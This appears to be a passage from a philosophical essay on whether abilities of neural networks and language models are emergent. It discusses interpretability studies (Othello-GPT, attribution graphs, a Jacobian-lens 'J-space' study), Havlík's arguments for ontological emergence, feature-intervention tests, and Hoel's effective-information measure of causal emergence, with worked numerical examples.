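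By Knox's standard, the board representation is novel because it helps to explain the model's choices in terms that don't appear in a list of weights or moves. By Bedau's standard, its novelty depends on what one wants to derive. One can almost always tell from the rules of Othello which moves the model will accept, without a simulation, but predicting its rare mistakes may well require going through the rules one by one.

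We can learn little about sudden abilities from Othello-GPT, however, because Li and colleagues did not compare models of increasing size to see when the ability to play legal moves appeared. Their results are evidence of a new internal description, but they do not show a jump in ability that the description explains.

### Tracing circuits in large language models

Researchers have also found circuits in models trained on ordinary text, especially for grammar. Millière and Buckner describe a study where erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. They also cite work that identified circuits for this task and for sentences where a phrase appears away from its usual place. These findings show that some abilities of language models have structured internal causes, but they cover only a small part of what the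 models do.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, developed a more general method called attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another and the output. They used it to study simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

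Krakauer and colleagues quote a discouraging remark from this work that, even in fairly simple contexts, the model's mechanisms "can apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If this is right, large language models may come close to Bedau's idea of a system whose behaviour can be derived only by simulation. The word "apparently" matters, though, because the multiplication networks also seemed to lack a compact description until someone used a different transform. Knox also doesn't require a faithful account of everything a model does. A few variables could explain one ability well even if the whole network had no compact description.

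### Words that a model is ready to say

Anthropic researchers looked for variables of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They started from the words a model might say. For each token, they calculated which direction in the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later. The calculation averages over 1,000 prompts. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, it uses

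$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $t'$ is the same position or a later one. This matrix describes how a small change in one layer typically affects the last layer, from which the model reads off its next token. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens. They found that only about 25 of the token directions were meaningfully active at a time, and they call the part of the activations made up of small combinations of these directions the J-space.

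One of their examples is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

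The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. They used a different method to find a representation of each hidden intermediate concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part usually accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer on 28% of trials, and on 6% when the researchers stopped that part from affecting the J-space. For these questions, a few variables accounted for most of the effect on the answer.

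Another experiment supports the idea that the model's middle layers use coarse-grained variables. The researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 artificial blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations shifted smoothly as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, they usually settled close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Small differences in the blend then had little effect, as expected if the model had replaced a continuous quantity with a choice between two values.

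These results have some limitations. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it worked much better for countries than for number words. In one test, the researchers swapped the subject of a question, such as France for China, and checked whether the model gave the capital, language or continent of the new country. Across all categories, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Anthropic also ran the main experiments on its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

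The J-space is a partial success by Knox's standard. It provides new variables that, for some questions, screen off most of the other activations. But it doesn't provide anything like the formula for modular addition. Knowing that "spider" is active helps to predict an answer of 8, and changing it to "ant" changes the answer, but the lens does not show how the model gets from spiders to the number of their legs. The rest of the network does that, and there may be no short description of how.

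The J-space doesn't explain how the model does some other tasks. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model said that the passage was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. So the J-space variable did not screen off the other information about the language that the model used for writing.

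The researchers also suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, apart from those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this test reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step almost to zero. Scores on MMLU hardly changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found a tipping point on MMLU under continuous metrics, which makes it one of the better candidates for a real jump. Whatever allows Sonnet 4.5 to answer MMLU questions seems to be mostly outside the J-space. On GSM8K, another benchmark with a tipping point, suppressing the J-space did much more damage when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working. The researchers suggest that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. A compact explanation of the same ability might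 therefore have to refer to different things depending on whether the model can write before it answers.

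## Can a trained network have causal powers that its weights and arithmetic lack?

The trigonometric formula for modular addition is good evidence that one network is explanatorily novel, but not that it is causally novel, because the formula describes what the weights already do. A causally novel network would have a power that its parts lack even in their actual arrangement. This is hard to rule out for most things, because nobody has a complete account of what their parts do. But the developers of a trained network have every weight and the program that uses it, so they can work out what effects the parts are sufficient to produce.

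### Following the arithmetic

Consider a network small enough to run by hand. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each of which is 0 or 1, and its job is to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and an output $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,a+b) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,a+b-1) \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

If both inputs are 0, all three values are 0. If only one input is 1, then $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so the output is 1. If both are 1, then $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 1, so the output is 0. Neither hidden unit could produce these outputs alone, but the connected units can. Anyone who knows the three formulas can work out all four outputs, so the network has no power beyond those of its units connected in this way.

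A language model does the same kind of thing at enormous length. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and $\theta_\ell$ for that layer's weights, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = F_\ell(h_\ell;\,\theta_\ell)$$

where $F_\ell$ consists of additions, multiplications and a few fixed functions. Going through the layers in order leads from the prompt to a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Given the weights, the prompt and the random choices, the arithmetic allows only one output.

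If a model's ability to add had a fundamentally new power to affect what the model writes, some output should differ from the one that the network's arithmetic gives. Someone who repeated the same steps on another computer, or on paper, would get a different token. The mismatch would be like the missing energy in beta decay that led physicists to a new force. There seems to be no known case of such a mismatch, and an engineer who found one would have good reason to check for damaged memory first.

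The same reasoning applies to training. Each training step computes new weights from the old ones and a batch of text. Even when an ability appears suddenly, its appearance follows from this arithmetic, given the starting weights and the order of the text.

Numbers don't cause anything, and the real causes are electrical states in a chip. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the ordinary physics of the circuits is enough to carry out each step. The evidence for that premise is good. A chip multiplies two numbers the same way whether they belong to a model that can add or one that can't, and the computer industry relies on this. A defender of strong emergence would have to claim that electrons start to behave differently when the numbers they represent make up a capable model.

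### Sampling and rounding

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic. The same prompt often gets different answers, which can make it seem that the arithmetic does not determine the output. Havlík discusses two reasons for this variation, random sampling and rounding.

Sampling is the step where the program picks a token. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1. The program draws a number between 0 and 1. It writes "yes" if the number is below 0.6, "no" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "maybe" otherwise, so a draw of 0.72 gives "no". The draws usually come from a formula that starts from a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws.

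If the draws came from a truly random physical process, the arithmetic would fix only the probabilities, and a new causal power would have to change how often each output occurred, which could be tested. If the arithmetic gave "yes" a probability of 0.6, then "yes" should come up about 6,000 times in 10,000 draws, with a standard deviation of about 50. If it came up 6,500 times in run after run, something other than the stated arithmetic would be affecting the output, though a faulty random-number generator would be a far likelier explanation than a new causal power.

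Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Graphics chips split long sums among many parallel processes, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and all the later text depends on that choice.

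"The arithmetic" must therefore mean the arithmetic a machine performs, including its rounding rule and the order of its operations. Two machines that round differently perform slightly different calculations. If the order varies with the timing of parallel processes, it must also be held fixed, like the seed. This variation comes from small events among the parts, so it doesn't support the idea that the whole has a power the parts lack.

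### What the argument leaves open

Checking a network's outputs can't rule out a feature that has no effects. If running the network produced a conscious experience that caused nothing, every output would be the same as without the experience. Checking outputs also can't rule out an additional power that always causes the same output as the arithmetic. But that would be the kind of systematic coincidence that Kim found implausible, and there would be no reason to believe in it.

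The argument does not carry over to brains either, because nobody has both a complete list of a brain's connections and a tested rule for calculating its next state. So someone who thinks, as Wilson does, that human free will is strongly emergent can accept that language models have no new powers.

The argument also doesn't make the abilities any less real. The small network above really can detect when exactly one input is 1. For many purposes, describing it that way is more useful than giving the three formulas, even though the description adds no causal power to them.

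### Havlík's case for emergence

Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that the abilities of neural networks are ontologically emergent, meaning that their emergence is a fact about what exists and not only about what people can predict. He starts from the fact that each artificial neuron does only simple arithmetic, yet a network of them can learn to recognise a cat in a picture it has never seen. No single neuron or layer has this ability, which is spread across the weights.

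He attributes such abilities largely to nonlinearity. If each layer only multiplied its inputs by a table of weights, two layers would be no better than one, because

$$W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$$

and a single table $W_2W_1$ would do the work of both. The nonlinear functions between layers prevent this collapse. They can also make a system very sensitive to small changes, and Havlík compares networks with the weather. He cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ had as much effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh.

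Havlík concludes that the level of neurons and the level of abilities are "symmetrically irreducible", meaning that we cannot analytically infer a network's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, or the neurons' behaviour from the abilities. He takes Bedau's idea that some things can be derived only by simulation and adapts it to training. On this view, the only way to find out which abilities a network will acquire is to train it.

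If this is right, arguments about metrics are largely irrelevant. Havlík asks us to imagine that people had only ever built very large models. Nobody would know that smaller models lacked an ability, so nobody could call it emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition. But the large models would still have the ability, and it would still have causes. He adds that phase transitions in physics depend on quantities such as temperature, and the number of particles is only a background condition. In his view, definitions based on size, sharpness or loss describe features that accompany emergence and leave out what happens inside the network.

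The example of the missing small models is convincing, because an ability's relation to the network that has it can't depend on whether someone trained a smaller network for comparison. Disputes about metrics still matter to whether an ability appears abruptly with scale, but Havlík's kind of emergence does not require abruptness.

### Do his premises support a new power?

Calling emergence "ontological" does not settle whether it is strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both weak and strong emergence as ontological, because on both views the features of the whole are real and distinct. Havlík writes that emergent phenomena form a new order of existence with special laws, but he does not clearly claim that networks have powers beyond their arithmetic.

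A network's nonlinearity is not evidence that it has a new causal power. The small network above has to be nonlinear, because a linear formula would give the same total output for the two cases where the inputs match as for the two where they differ, and the task requires totals of 0 and 2 respectively. Yet three short formulas still give every output. The encyclopedia likewise describes nonlinearity, and the practical unpredictability that comes with it, as a hallmark of *weak* emergence.

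Sensitivity to small changes is no better as evidence. Summers and Dinneen changed a weight at the start of training and showed that tiny differences can lead to a different trained network, but they did not show that a finished network is equally sensitive. Havlík himself points out that chaotic systems are deterministic. Extreme sensitivity in a finished network would count against explanatory novelty of Knox's kind, since a good higher-level description has to stay the same when many of the details vary.

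The claim of symmetrical irreducibility combines two very different claims, that one can't infer the neurons' behaviour from the network's abilities and that one can't infer the abilities from the neurons' behaviour. The first is also true of a wall, since one can't infer the weight of each brick from the wall's total weight, and hardly anyone would call the wall emergent for that reason. The second is more interesting. If the only way to derive an ability is to run the network, the ability is explanatorily novel by Bedau's standard. But running the network derives its behaviour from its parts, so this premise implies that the parts are sufficient.

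The premise is also too strong as a claim about all networks. Havlík doubts that anyone could deduce how a system generalises from a detailed description of each neuron's activity, but Nanda and colleagues came close to doing so for a network trained on modular addition. Large language models may differ, but that would have to be shown case by case.

Havlík also appeals to thermodynamics. Many philosophers doubt that its laws follow from statistical mechanics alone, since the derivations seem to need approximations and experimental input from the higher level. Even if these philosophers are right, a gap in the derivation would be no reason to think that a gas pushes on a piston harder than its molecules do.

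In his reply to Lu and colleagues, who explained many abilities by in-context learning, he argues that the prompt is an integral part of the network's activity and that nothing at the level of neurons distinguishes examples from the task. He concludes that it is a mistake to credit an ability to the examples and not to the model. He is right that examples would be useless to a network with random weights. But the weights and the examples can both be causally relevant, and we can test each by changing it while holding the other fixed. If removing the examples changes the answer, the examples are causally relevant.

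### Changing a feature inside the network

Researchers can do the same with features inside the network. Suppose they suspect that a certain direction $v$ in the activations represents whether a noun is plural. If $v$ has length 1, the feature's value is $h\cdot v$, which is how far the activations $h$ extend in that direction. To change the value from $c$ to $c'$, they replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + (c'-c)\,v$$

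and let the later layers run as usual.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, $h = (2, 1)$, and the feature's direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The feature's value is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. To change it to $-1$, the researchers subtract $3v$, which gives $h' = (0.2, -1.4)$. The rest of the layer's information lies in the perpendicular direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$, where the value is 1 both before and after. If the output changes, the feature made the difference, because nothing else in that layer changed.

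In a thorough test, researchers also do the reverse. They keep the feature at 2, change the perpendicular value from, say, 1 to 5, and check that the output stays the same. A feature that passes both tests plays the role that redness played for Sophie the pigeon. The edits to Othello-GPT's board and the swap of "spider" for "ant" were tests in which researchers changed the feature itself.

These tests can mislead because an edit may push the activations into a combination that no real text would produce, and the network's reaction may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking the new value from a run on a real prompt, and by checking that edits of the same size in random directions have less effect.

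According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carl Craver uses a similar standard to defend higher-level powers in neuroscience. He argues that they are real because they meet the conditions for causal relevance in a manipulation-based account of explanation. The encyclopedia interprets his view as a form of weak emergence, and the same interpretation suits neural networks.

A successful edit requires no new causal power, because the edited activations are still activations. Suppose the next unit computes $\max(0,\, 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2)$. Its output is 2 before the edit and 0 afterwards, and anyone can calculate both results without mentioning plural nouns. The edited run consists entirely of steps like this, so its result can't be evidence of a power beyond them. The result may still support the claim that the feature has a distinct causal role, since it shows which of the many differences among activations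 matter to the output.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence uses information theory to compare how strongly causes and effects are connected in detailed and coarse descriptions of the same system. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact state of every particle in the room would be enough to predict the reading. But the temperature was necessary for that reading and the exact state wasn't, because countless other arrangements of the particles would have produced the same reading.

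The original version of the theory, which Hoel published with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, measures causal strength by a quantity called effective information. In *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016), he explains how to calculate it. One sets the system to each of its $n$ possible states equally often, records what happens next, and works out how much the chosen state reveals about the next one. If $T_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$, then

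$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{T_{ij}}{\bar{T}_j}, \qquad \bar{T}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k T_{kj}$$

where $\bar{T}_j$ is the overall probability that the next state is $j$, and terms with $T_{ij}=0$ count as zero. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

One of Hoel's examples has four states. The first three move at random among themselves, and the fourth always stays where it is:

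$$T_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/3 & \text{if } i \le 3 \text{ and } j \le 3\\ 1 & \text{if } i = j = 4\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If each state is equally likely at the start, each is also equally likely at the next step, so every $\bar{T}_j$ is 1/4. Setting the system to one of the first three states raises the probability of each possible successor from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits. Setting it to the fourth state raises that state's probability from 1/4 to 1, a gain of 2 bits. The average is $(3 \times 0.415 + 2)/4$, or about 0.81 bits.

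Merging the first three states into one gives a system with two states, each of which always leads back to itself. Setting the merged system to either state determines the next state, so its effective information is 1 bit. That is 0.19 bits more than the detailed system has, and Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. Having fewer states lowers the maximum effective information from 2 bits to 1, but the merged system reaches 100% of its maximum, while the detailed system reaches only 41%.

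The gain is not a new power in Wilson's sense, because the merged state can't bring about anything that the three states and their transition probabilities don't. The detailed description already implies that the system will never leave the group of three, since the three probabilities of 1/3 add up to 1. Hoel says that causal emergence can occur when the coarse description is fully reducible to the detailed one, and he attributes the gain to a reduction in uncertainty.

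### How often should each state occur?

Critics have objected to the assumption that all states are equally likely. The four-state example shows why this matters. In the detailed description, each state comes up a quarter of the time. In the merged description, the group and the fourth state each come up half the time, which means that the three states inside the group come up only a sixth of the time each. The two descriptions therefore have different sets of interventions behind them. Using the same set for both gives these results:

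| How often each state comes up | Detailed description | Merged description |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A sixth for each of the first three, a half for the fourth | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The gain disappears in both rows. The same would happen in any example, because merging states can never increase this kind of information if the underlying interventions stay the same. The extra 0.19 bits come entirely from setting the system to the fourth state more often.

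In his 2016 paper, Hoel accepts that coarse descriptions work by changing the distribution of interventions, and treats this as the point of the theory. He compares it with communication, where a sender can get more information through a noisy channel by using some signals more often than others. He answers the charge that the experimenter is imposing the distribution by arguing that nature's own effects on a system may also have statistical regularities, some of which may match a coarse description. This reply is reasonable, but it makes causal emergence depend on a system's surroundings as well as on the system.

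Using the frequencies that occur naturally also has problems. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, point out that a light switch would then have more or less power over a bulb depending on how often someone used it. The four-state system, left alone, never leaves the group where it started, so its observed behaviour would give zero bits at either level. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, defend equal probabilities because the result then depends only on the transition probabilities.

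But assigning equal probabilities can give absurd results too. Comolatti and Hoel imagine a plant that died because a friend forgot to water it. The Queen of England didn't water it either, and a method that weights every possible intervention equally gives her failure as much weight as the friend's. A third option is to consider only states close to the actual one. Comolatti and Hoel tested about a dozen measures of causation with all three options and found cases of causal emergence throughout.

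Hoel's 2025 version depends less on the choice of probabilities. It measures how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects, averages each measure over all transitions, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. With equal probabilities, the detailed four-state description scores 0.33 and the merged description scores 1. The merged description still scores 1 if the group has a probability of three quarters, as it does in the detailed description. Merging the states into two pairs instead, with the fourth state grouped with one of the others, lowers the score to 0.11.

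This answers the objection about mismatched interventions, but a simpler objection remains. The merged description scores higher partly because it leaves out which of the three states will come next, which is uncertain, and keeps only that a system in the group will still be in the group at the next step, which is certain. Both facts are also true in the detailed description. The score is useful for finding groups of states that behave as a unit, and such a group may well have a distinct causal role. Comolatti and Hoel mention critics who think effective information captures only "explanatory" causation, and those critics seem to be right when the question is whether there is a new power.

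A description can also score high despite losing detail. In another of Hoel's examples, merging seven states whose transition probabilities differ still raises effective information from 0.81 bits to 1, even though the merged description predicts the detailed states less well. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work that, to prevent this, requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

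### From four states to a language model

A trained network with fixed weights has no randomness for a coarse description to remove, but causal emergence can also occur in deterministic systems if several states lead to the same next state. For example, if the first three of four states all move to the first, and the fourth stays put, the effective information is again 0.81 bits, and merging the three again raises it to 1. In Hoel's larger example with six logic gates, a coarse description raises the effective information from 2.43 bits to 3. Neural networks often contain such many-to-one steps, since a unit that computes $\max(0, x)$ gives 0 for every negative $x$.

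Effective information is harder to calculate for a language model. A layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible states. Nearly all of them are combinations that no text could produce, so giving them equal weight would repeat the mistake about the Queen on a much larger scale. Researchers would have to choose a more realistic set of interventions, and the result would depend on their choice. *Causal Geometry* (2020) accepts this dependence and defines the best causal model by how well a system's behaviour matches the interventions available. That is a sensible way to choose a description for a purpose, but a fundamentally new power should not depend on which interventions an experimenter can make.

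Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, measured a related quantity in GPT-2, Gemma and OpenLlama models. They estimated how much information one layer's activations carry about the next layer's for the last token of a sequence, processed in the context of all the earlier tokens. They subtracted the average estimate for the sequence's tokens when each was fed in alone. The difference rose steeply on eight arithmetic tasks as model size increased from about $10^8$ to $10^{10}$ parameters.

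Despite the similar pattern, Chen and colleagues say that their measure is a different notion from the emergent abilities of language models. Their measure also doesn't capture causal emergence in Hoel's sense. Hoel compares two descriptions of the same system, whereas they compare a token in context with tokens on their own, which are different inputs to the network. They also use ordinary text rather than a chosen set of interventions, so a high value could reflect which words tend to occur together in the test sentences.
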